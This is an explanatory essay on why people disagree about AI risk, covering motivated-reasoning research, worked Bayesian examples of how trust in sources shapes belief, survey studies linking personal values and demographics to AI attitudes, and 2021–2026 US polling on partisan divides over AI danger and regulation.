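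Even the basic bias does not always appear. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. The topics were very divisive at the time, yet Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every one. For some topics, people of either party did much better when the data pointed one way than when the same problem was reversed. This could be because they shared an expectation about the answer.

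These studies give little reason to think that clever people are more biased than others. They offer better evidence that people are modestly biased towards their own side, to a degree that varies by topic. These findings weaken a common argument for dismissing experts on the other side of the AI debate, that they are intelligent enough to fool themselves.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Kahan and colleagues expect the bias only where a factual belief has come to signal membership in a group, which they think is rare. For example, Americans do not divide by party over antibiotics or mobile phone radiation.

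### The same pattern without loyalty

Democrats and Republicans differ in their existing beliefs as well as their loyalties. For a typical liberal, a table showing that a gun ban increased crime is both unwelcome and surprising. The experiment cannot separate these two reactions, and surprise could also make her check the table again. Someone who finds an extra $10,000 in her bank account will probably read the statement twice, even though she would love it to be true. If numerate people are better at finding mistakes once they look, surprise alone could produce the pattern that Kahan's team found.

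In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised the possibility that people who reason well rely more on what they already believe about a topic. An experimenter who records only their party would then mistake this for party loyalty. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) also questions whether the mechanism Kahan describes involves a motive.

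Yu and Opfer tested the idea with 1,000 adults recruited through an online job marketplace. Before showing participants a table of data, they asked what each person expected gun control or a new skin cream to do. They found no motivated numeracy when they compared people by politics. When they compared people by their expectations, they did find the pattern, with numeracy helping more when the data agreed with what the person had expected. This was also true for the skin cream, which is not a partisan issue. Although the cream was imaginary, 57% of participants expected it to make rashes worse.

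This result is neat, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had not planned the comparison by expectations, and only about half the answers were correct, which is what guessing would produce. In the two versions where the right answer was a decrease, in crime or in rashes, the more numerate people did worse than the others. That is hard to explain on any theory, and it may mean that many participants were not paying attention.

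People who are unsure of their arithmetic have a good reason to consider what they expected the table to show, even though their opinion of gun bans does not change what it shows. Suppose a woman gets puzzles like this right 60% of the time, and before seeing the table she thinks there is a 70% chance that the study will favour gun bans. She then calculates that it goes against them. Her odds that the study favours the bans should be 0.7/0.3 × 0.4/0.6, or about 1.56, which is a probability of 61%, so she should trust her expectation over her sums. If she got such puzzles right 90% of the time, the probability would fall to about 21%, and she should trust the sums. This defence therefore works better for people who are bad with numbers.

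### Two readers and a warning

Most people hear about AI through claims from companies, researchers and campaigners rather than seeing the results themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust each source. People who start from the same prior beliefs can end up disagreeing because they trust different sources.

Suppose Carla and David both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Then an employee of the laboratory that built it warns the public about it. Carla thinks employees risk their careers by speaking out, so they seldom do it without cause. She puts the probability of a warning at 80% if the system is dangerous and 20% if it is not. David thinks laboratories like to make their products sound powerful, and that a company with a dangerous system would keep its staff quiet. He puts the probability of a warning at 40% if the system is dangerous and 60% if it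 is not.

- Carla's likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Her odds go from 1 to 4, so her probability rises to 80%.
- David's likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. His odds go from 1 to 0.67, so his probability falls to 40%.

Carla and David started with the same estimate and read the same warning, but their estimates are now 40 percentage points apart. If a second employee independently gives the same warning, Carla will reach about 94% and David about 31%. Nothing in the example depends on what either of them wants, though an onlooker could easily conclude that each heard what they wanted to hear. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that rational people can move in opposite directions like this when they differ in their other beliefs about the situation. Druckman and McGrath (2019) made a similar argument about climate change, noting that people who want to be accurate may still disagree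 about which sources are credible.

People seem to take a source's interests into account. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025) sets out mathematically how people should respond to political sources, given how expert and biased they think those sources are. In two studies, people's opinions generally moved in the direction the model predicted, though sometimes by more or less than predicted. A source was more persuasive when it made a claim that went against its own leaning. Carla and David could both accept this principle, but they disagree about which way a laboratory employee leans, because Carla thinks a warning hurts the company and David thinks it is advertising.

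A person's prior belief can also affect whom they trust afterwards. Suppose there are two kinds of employee. A candid one gives a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, while a promoter gives one 90% of the time regardless. A sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous and that the employee is equally likely to be either kind. She would expect a warning from a candid employee with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and from a promoter with probability 0.9. After hearing a warning, she should lower the probability that the employee is candid from 50% to about 16%. For someone who already thinks there is a 90% chance of danger, it falls only to about 45%. The sceptic has good reason to trust the employee less for saying something she finds improbable, and this will make her harder to persuade next time.

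This explanation is flexible enough that researchers can make almost any response look rational if they choose David's likelihoods after seeing how he responded. Loyalty could also have shaped the beliefs he started from. If he distrusts laboratories only because his friends do, his calculation is correct but relies on assumptions he took from his group. The motivated reasoning account is no less flexible when researchers infer people's motives from their conclusions.

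### What could separate the explanations

Researchers can reduce this flexibility by asking people about their assumptions first. Before any employee had spoken, they could ask David how probable a warning would be if the danger were real and if it were not. If he thinks a warning is less likely when the danger is real (0.4 against 0.6), silence must seem more likely to him when it is real (0.6 against 0.4). Hearing no warning should therefore raise his probability of danger from 50% to 60%, while Carla's should fall to 20%. The researchers could then tell some people like David about a warning and others about a laboratory whose employees had stayed silent. If both groups became less worried, differences in trust could not explain it, because no one can coherently expect to be reassured whatever happens.

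Measuring beliefs and loyalties separately also helps. Stagnaro and colleagues partly did this by accounting for what each person already believed about the policy. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their prior belief, and 8 points more likely when it matched their politics. The political effect was only slightly larger, at 9.3 points, in the analysis that didn't account for prior beliefs. This is some of the better evidence that loyalty has its own effect, but a survey question about a policy can't capture everything a person believes. Liberals and conservatives may also differ in how much they trust researchers or city governments, and beliefs like those could explain some of the 8 points.

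A more direct approach is to change people's motive without changing the evidence. Researchers could tell some participants that they will have to explain their answer to members of their own camp, and others that they will explain it to a mixed panel, so that both groups have a reason to be careful. If only beliefs and trust matter, the audience's loyalties should make no difference to what people think a table shows. If people facing their own camp lean further towards its position, they are probably protecting their place in it. Cohen's welfare experiments changed the motive and the evidence together, because a party's position is also evidence about the policy.

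Paying people for correct answers is a popular alternative, but the results are harder to interpret. A smaller gap between the parties could mean that the money outweighed loyalty, or that it made people check answers they would otherwise have accepted because they were unsurprising. People may also say things they do not believe, so some of what looks like distorted reasoning may only be distorted reporting. Researchers can test for this by offering the money only after taking the table away. The offer then cannot change how carefully anyone read the numbers, so any improvement must come from people reporting more honestly what they had already worked out. *Do you really believe that?* (2024) describes a study that used economic incentives to test whether people who deny climate change, for example, believe what they are saying.

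### Does the cause of a belief matter to its truth?

Even if experiments like these eventually showed that loyalty explains most of what one camp believes about AI, the camp could still be right. An investor may believe that AI is safe because he owns shares in an AI company, and AI may still be safe. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it.

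The cause of a belief can matter in a more limited way, because people often treat someone's belief as evidence that it is true. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the person would have believed the same thing if it were false. Suppose the investor would call AI safe with probability 0.9 whether or not it was safe. The likelihood ratio is 1, so his opinion should not change anyone's mind. If he would call it safe with probability 0.9 when it was safe but 0.6 when it was not, the ratio is 1.5, and his opinion would raise a listener's probability that AI is safe from 50% to 60%.

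We can't judge how reliable a belief is just from knowing that it came from a group. An engineer may think a system is unsafe only because her colleagues do, but if they have tested it and would have told her if it had passed, her belief still depends indirectly on the facts. The hundredth person in an information cascade, by contrast, would have agreed with the others whatever he had read himself.

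People's belief in a claim is evidence against it only if they are more likely to believe it when it is false. A salesman, for example, might praise a product most warmly when he is desperate to get rid of it. Loyalty alone usually doesn't have this effect, because it leads people to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Suppose someone went from 50% to 80% confidence in a claim because everyone at work agreed with it. If she then learns that they would have agreed whether or not it was true, she should return to 50%, not drop to 20%.

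Listeners can check an argument, unlike an opinion, without trusting the person who makes it. People who badly want to find a mistake in the other side's reasoning sometimes find a real one. If Kahan's explanation of his own experiment is right, some partisans read the gun-ban table correctly because they disliked the first answer that came to mind.

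## Which predispositions go with which beliefs about AI?

Before they hear any claim about AI, some people dislike new technology, some avoid risks of every kind, and some expect the world to end soon. Surveys have found that outlooks like these correlate with particular beliefs about AI, though usually only weakly. Most of the surveys covered AI in places like hospitals, police departments and offices, and very few covered human extinction.

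### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to study why people fear some hazards more than others. They asked people how risky dozens of technologies and activities were, and how new, controllable or deadly each one seemed. The answers fell into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is highest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm, and unfamiliarity is highest for those that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or not yet understood by scientists.

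The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

AI seems likely to score high on both of Slovic's qualities. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. The two qualities help explain why most people fear nuclear power more than cars, but they are less useful for explaining why two people disagree about AI. People may disagree partly because they picture different things. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may think of a familiar tool, while someone who has just read about runaway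 superintelligence may think of something closer to a nuclear accident.

Slovic and his colleagues also described the affect heuristic, in which people judge a technology by one overall feeling instead of estimating its risks and benefits separately. People who like a technology judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the opposite. In experiments from 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others found that this pattern grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. People who were told that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits also tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

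The heuristic can mislead, because a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. Some people who fear losing control of AI also expect enormous benefits if control succeeds, so a single feeling about AI cannot explain everything they believe. Liking an outcome is also different from expecting it. Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked about 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future. A statement's average risk and benefit ratings almost perfectly predicted how good or bad people thought it was overall. Its perceived likelihood made no clear difference to that judgement.

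### Four values and six uses of AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run in April and May 2021, of 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course on AI. The survey measured four values: individualism and egalitarianism (both from Kahan's worldview scales), a general dislike of risk, and techno-scepticism (discomfort with new technology and distrust of those who develop it).

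People then said how far they agreed that AI would benefit them, that it would benefit society, and that it should be used, carefully managed and regulated by the government. They answered for AI in general and for six particular uses: predictive policing, automated work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and autonomous weapons.

The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a diagram of arrows from supposed causes to effects. They drew arrows from the four values, and from traits such as age, income and politics, to the benefits people expected from AI. They also drew arrows from all of these to people's support for using and governing AI. They then estimated how strong each arrow had to be to reproduce the correlations in the data.

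Individualists, egalitarians and people who dislike risk were more willing than others to see AI used, while techno-sceptics were less willing. The results for egalitarians and people who dislike risk surprised the researchers, because both groups tend to be wary of other new technologies. People who expected benefits from AI were much more likely to support its use, but expecting benefits had far less to do with their views on governing it. Support for government regulation depended more on broad preferences such as individualism and political orientation. For example, older and more conservative people were more hesitant about using AI but less keen on government regulation.

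To see how much the values mattered, the researchers compared how much of the variation in opinion the model explained with and without the arrows leading from those values.

| Opinion about AI | Explained with the values | Explained without them |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| It will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| It should be used | 47% | 46% |
| It should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
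| The government should regulate it | 20% | 8% |

The values therefore explain a good deal of the variation in people's opinions about governing AI, though most of it remains unexplained. Removing them from the model barely changes how well it predicts support for using AI, because the model still includes the benefits each person expects. The model fitted support for use less well than the other opinions, and the researchers advise caution about that result.

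Another reason for caution is that people may judge AI by how they feel about it (the affect heuristic). Someone who likes AI will probably say both that it is beneficial and that it should be used, so the two answers may measure the same feeling. The public also made no significant distinction between benefits to themselves and benefits to society for any of the six uses, as one would expect if they judged both by a single feeling.

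Like Dake's egalitarian scale, the techno-scepticism scale comes close to measuring opinions about technology directly. Its statements included "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". Some people may have had AI in mind when they answered.

The result for egalitarians is harder to interpret. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. But that doesn't easily explain why egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of AI weapons, while egalitarian students were less supportive. The survey's wording may explain the result instead. Statements against individualism or egalitarianism had made the scales unreliable in pilot surveys, so the final version used only statements in favour. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would then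 score high on both values and also agree that AI should be used. The results changed little when the researchers excluded the least attentive participants, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because people who tend to agree may still be paying attention.

The data cannot show that values shape opinions about AI, because the researchers assumed that direction of causation in their model. They argued, reasonably, that few people in 2021 had thought enough about AI for it to change their values. They also asked about values first, so that questions about AI would not influence those answers. But they acknowledge that a model with different causal paths could fit the same correlations equally well.

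The argument has also weakened over time. The surveys took place about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, and people now have more experience of AI and stronger feelings about it. According to Pew Research Center (2025), half of US adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 13 percentage points from 2021. Basic values normally change slowly, so they are unlikely to explain much of that rise.

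### Types of opinion

Other researchers use latent class analysis to find groups of people who give similar answers to many questions. They choose the number of groups, and a computer finds the typical answers for each group that best fit the data. Rafe and colleagues applied this method to an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 US adults. Six of the nine questions were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, false information, loss of human connection and lost jobs, and the other three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

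| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned about each risk; most distrust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned about each risk |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned about each risk |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Mixed, but more excited and trusting than the others |

Being male was the strongest predictor of belonging to the AI Ambivalents, the least worried group. Men had 1.96 times women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, so if there were 17 AI Ambivalents for every 100 Concerned Pragmatists among women, there would be about 33 among otherwise similar men. Black respondents had 1.4 times White respondents' odds of being in Extreme Alarm, the most worried group, rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. People aged 65 or over were less likely than those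 aged 30 to 49 to be in either the most or the least worried group.

These differences are real, but they don't help much in predicting which group someone belongs to. Traits such as sex, age, education, politics, race and income together gave a McFadden's pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement on guessing from the groups' overall sizes.

People in the Extreme Alarm group also worried more about speeding, drunk drivers and other dangers on local roads. The largest gaps between groups were 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale. Rafe and colleagues see this as support for the cultural theory of risk, because people who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. But they did not measure worldviews, and people who are generally anxious or who habitually pick the strongest answer would show the same pattern. The habit of picking the strongest answer may also have helped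 to create the groups, because answers to the six concern questions, which shared one scale, remained more alike within each group than the method assumes.

*Whose AI?*, an earlier study by Bao, Krause and colleagues, used data from 2020 to divide 2,700 Americans into five groups. The largest, about a third of the sample, had negative views of AI. Neither study found a group that was simply enthusiastic, although enthusiasm is common among technology investors. National surveys of this kind can easily miss small groups. Rafe and colleagues, for instance, rejected a five-group version of their results partly because the smallest group contained only 1.5% of the sample.

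Beliefs about AI's economic effects also fall into types. In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which later appeared in Public Opinion Quarterly. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four types: Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers expect AI to improve workers' skills, create jobs, raise wages and lower prices, according to Northeastern Global News. Substituters expect it to replace workers and worsen economic conditions. Skeptics and Uncertains have no such clear expectations.

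The first two types differ most on policy. Complementers favour help for workers who have to adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance. Substituters favour restrictions, such as taxes on automation, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Magistro describes Substituters as "significantly more likely" to support restrictions, which means the difference is probably not due to chance, though it may not be large.

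Substituters' views on immigration give reason to doubt that people first decide what AI will do to jobs and then choose a policy, because keeping foreigners out would do little to stop software from replacing workers. Some Substituters may have long wanted to protect existing jobs from any competition and now see AI as one more competitor. Others may believe that one group can gain only at another's expense, and so see both immigrants and machines as threats. Substituters also don't have to believe that AI will escape human control, since a machine only has to do a job cheaply to replace a worker.

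### Gender, personality and nationality

Men's greater support for AI is one of the more consistent findings. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that American men were more supportive of developing AI than women, as were wealthy and educated people and those with experience of technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the same for men two years later. Beliefs about AI do not make anyone male, so this is one case where it is clear which came first. Some of the gap may come from the jobs people do and who stands to gain from AI, so it does not show that men are naturally less fearful. Men are more likely to work with computers, and 81% of the students in O'Shaughnessy's survey were men.

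Personality has received less attention, and the results concern narrower questions. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) is about why people believe predictions that AI makes about their own behaviour. Of the five broad traits psychologists usually measure, only conscientiousness was linked to belief, and more conscientious people found the predictions less convincing. Belief in the paranormal was more strongly linked to believing the predictions than a preference for analytical thinking was, and people who believed predictions from astrology were more likely to believe those from AI. This may help explain why some people overestimate what AI can do, but a person can believe an AI's predictions about their behaviour without expecting AI to take over the world.

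Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, experience, and innovation* that Americans' concerns about AI varied with their trust in science, their support for precaution over unrestricted innovation, and whether they had used a language model such as ChatGPT. Using a language model, like knowing about nanotechnology, may change people's opinions or only reflect the ones they already had.

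Most of this research comes from the United States, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025) warns that attitudes vary across cultures and regions. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) expected people in China to think extinction less likely than Americans do, partly because more collectivist societies may worry less about technology. The median Chinese estimate of the chance of extinction this century was instead higher, at 15% compared with 5%, although the difference was not statistically significant. The study surveyed only 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people and asked about extinction from any cause, so the result cannot show how people in either country see the danger from AI.

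### Who expects a catastrophe?

The best candidate for a predisposition towards believing in AI doom is the belief that the end of the world is near. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire about how soon people think the end will come, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They gave it to 1,409 American adults, chosen to include members of several Christian denominations, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

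In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), each participant also read about one of five kinds of global risk, picked at random. One kind was technological and included unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These links remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

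This is some of the most relevant evidence available, but it falls well short of showing that apocalyptic belief leads people to expect an AI catastrophe. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 participants read about technological risks. They judged how severe the risk was and what to do about it, not how likely AI was to kill everyone. The direction of influence is also unclear, because someone who becomes convinced that AI will destroy humanity has good reason to say that the end is near and that humans will cause it.

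These beliefs are difficult to measure. About a third of Billet's participants thought the world would end in their lifetime, whereas Coleman and colleagues cite a study in which only 3.1% of people expected human extinction within 100 years. The "end of the world" can mean divine judgement or the collapse of a way of life, neither of which necessarily means human extinction. Answers about extinction also depend on how the question is asked. When Coleman's team asked about extinction in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when the team asked other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

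There are so few studies that there is little basis for claiming that people who fear extinction from AI, or people who dismiss the risk, are a particular psychological type. Research on conspiracy thinking does not fill this gap, because *Suspicious of AI?* investigates what leads people to believe conspiracy theories about AI, not whether a conspiratorial outlook makes them expect catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who knew a particular technical term from AI safety were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Learning the term may have led them to worry, or worry may have led them to read about AI safety.

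The Russell Sage Foundation is funding four surveys over 18 months, of 2,000 people each, on beliefs about AI at work. If the surveys return to the same people, researchers could see whether those who decide that AI will replace workers later turn against immigration, or whether opposition to immigration comes first. They would still have to consider whether something else, such as losing a job, had caused both.

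## Are beliefs about AI dividing along party lines?

In the United States, Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans, but on many questions the two parties still give similar answers. The largest gaps appear when a question mentions a politician. Political scientists call it sorting when opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership. If this happens to AI, people may start to treat a belief about it as a sign of whose side someone is on. Kahan and his colleagues expect group loyalty to distort how people read evidence when a belief becomes such a sign.

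Polls can give very different impressions of how far beliefs about AI have divided along party lines. On 16 September 2026, PBS News published *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which covered a poll about AI and the environment, and Pew Research Center published *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Both headlines can be right because the pollsters asked different questions.

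### How the parties changed places

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The answers are some of the best evidence of change over time, because most other pollsters began asking about AI later or changed their questions. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest survey, which covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the share of each party who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

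| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties, so the gap between them hardly changed. ChatGPT's release in that period may have worried everyone. Since then, concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats. The parties were moving in opposite directions when their levels of concern met, which Pew Research Center reported under the headline *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The headline was easy to misread as a sign of growing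 agreement.

Among liberal Democrats, concern about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly. In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (70% to 58%). By 2026, Democrats were more likely to think so (75% to 68%).

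This looks like the start of sorting, but a 7-point gap is small, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from people changing their minds. Some Americans changed party between 2023 and 2026, so the Republicans in the latest survey are not quite the same people as before. If voters who were less worried about AI became Republicans, concern among Republicans would fall even if nobody's opinion had changed.

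### Do the parties disagree about the danger or the remedy?

Democrats and Republicans may see the same danger in AI and disagree only about what to do. A September 2026 online poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by Public First for Politico, seems to support this. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the results for the left and the right, which the poll defined by how people voted in 2024. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of the left and 44% of the right wanted to pause AI development.

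But "almost certainly" was only the most extreme answer. When people who saw a significant or moderate risk are included, the totals are 72% on the left and 61% on the right. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 14-point gap over a pause.

By a rough calculation, disagreement about the danger could explain about 8 of the 14 points between left and right in support for a pause, and disagreement about the remedy the other 6. Suppose that only people who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause. Then 81% of those people on the left wanted one (58 out of 72), compared with 72% on the right (44 out of 61). If as many people on the right had seen that risk as on the left, and 72% of those who saw it had still wanted a pause, support on the right would have been about 52% instead of 44%. Some people who see little risk of extinction probably also want a pause, for example to protect jobs,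 so the true split may be different.

Other polls also find a gap between the parties over the danger of AI. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several possible risks of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought there was a high risk of human extinction.

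The next table compares these results with others from 2026, including two surveys not mentioned earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March and 1,320 interviewed in June and July, most of them the same people. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in mid-September.

| Opinion | When | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap in points |
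|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | September | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| AI is at least a moderate risk to humanity | September | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI development should pause | September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
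| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| No new data centres in my area | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Trump is handling AI policy badly | September | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| Harris would have regulated AI better | February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Excluding the last two rows of the table, the parties differ by 0 to 16 points on the danger and by 7 to 22 points on priorities and remedies. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that the parties agree about the danger and disagree only about what to do. The largest gap in these rows is over regulation, but even there a majority of each party thinks the government has done too little.

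The rows do not form a trend, because the questions differ. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the ABC poll a few weeks later, 33% said there was a high risk of extinction. Both results could be accurate even if few people changed their minds, since someone can be concerned about a risk they consider small.

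In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most people in both parties said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more to the environment. The question about speed combines views on how dangerous AI is with views on what to do about it, so someone who cares a lot about beating China may think AI is dangerous and still not want to slow down.

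CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is some evidence against any large party divide. It reports that views of AI in a September survey of 2,051 adults did not closely follow age or partisanship. People who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. These findings are consistent with a gap of 10 or 15 points between the parties, since a gap of that size leaves many optimists and pessimists in both.

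The size of the gap also depends on the kind of harm. The parties disagreed about inequality and the environment long before AI, and they now disagree about AI's effects on both. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap almost twice as large as the one over extinction. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, but 57% of each party expected it to be good for medical research.

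Views on remedies vary in the same way. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently. The parties have long disagreed about international cooperation more generally.

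Opinions can also change quickly without becoming more partisan. Opposition to new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, opposition rose by about 12 points, so a change in who took part cannot explain the result. Local noise, electricity bills and water use affect people of either party.

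The gap may be wider in some places. In October, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that among likely voters in Georgia, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed more data centres. The question was not about the voter's own area, and people who would object to a data centre nearby may not mind one elsewhere. On regulation, Georgians looked much like the rest of the country. 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

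### What happens when a question mentions a politician

Knowing whether someone thinks safety matters more than innovation in AI barely helps in guessing whether they are a Democrat or a Republican. With equal numbers of each, a guess of the party in which their answer is more common will be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing whether they think Trump is handling AI policy badly raises this to 84%. Each figure is 50% plus half the percentage-point gap between the parties in the share holding that opinion.

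In *Trump and AI*, the same people answered both of those questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed about what mattered but disagreed about Trump. General opinions of him probably explain most of that disagreement, since 95% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans disapproved of his presidency as a whole. But while 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and another 42% were not sure.

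In the first survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73% of Democrats said Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump, and 68% of Republicans said she would have done worse. Few of them can have known much about what she would have done. But 22% of people in each party said she would have done about the same, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. AI is therefore less partisan than immigration, even when the question names both rivals.

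Trust in regulators may depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. A Democrat who wants strict rules might therefore oppose giving the Trump administration more power over AI, and pollsters could mistake that for opposition to regulation.

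Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant lead for Democrats. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 33% considered both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them.

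### How a new issue acquires sides

Sorting usually begins with politicians. One party's leaders take a position that the other party's leaders reject, and voters hear about the disagreement in the news. Voters may then adopt their party's position, as Cohen's students did with welfare, or leave a party whose position they dislike. If enough people do either, the issue becomes part of party identity, and newcomers to a party learn its position as they join.

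Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*) studied how this process starts. They surveyed American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed four AI laws from 2019 to 2022 through their hearings and votes. Neither party had a settled position then. Of the legislators surveyed, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported managing it carefully. When they had to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The rest thought its benefits were tremendous and its risks easy to address.

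The evidence for this early agreement is weaker than it appears. The researchers invited 7,355 legislators, but only 129 offices replied, about 43 of them Democratic and 84 Republican. With so few responses, a gap between the parties would need to be around 18 points to be statistically significant. The researchers could easily have missed gaps as large as most of those in the 2026 polls.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers, features of a debate that can make politicians fall back on their party's usual position. One is how people define the problem. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first said the software might be racially biased. Opponents denied this or called the danger theoretical. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that nobody could see how the software reached its results, and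 dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The legislature passed the new version unanimously.

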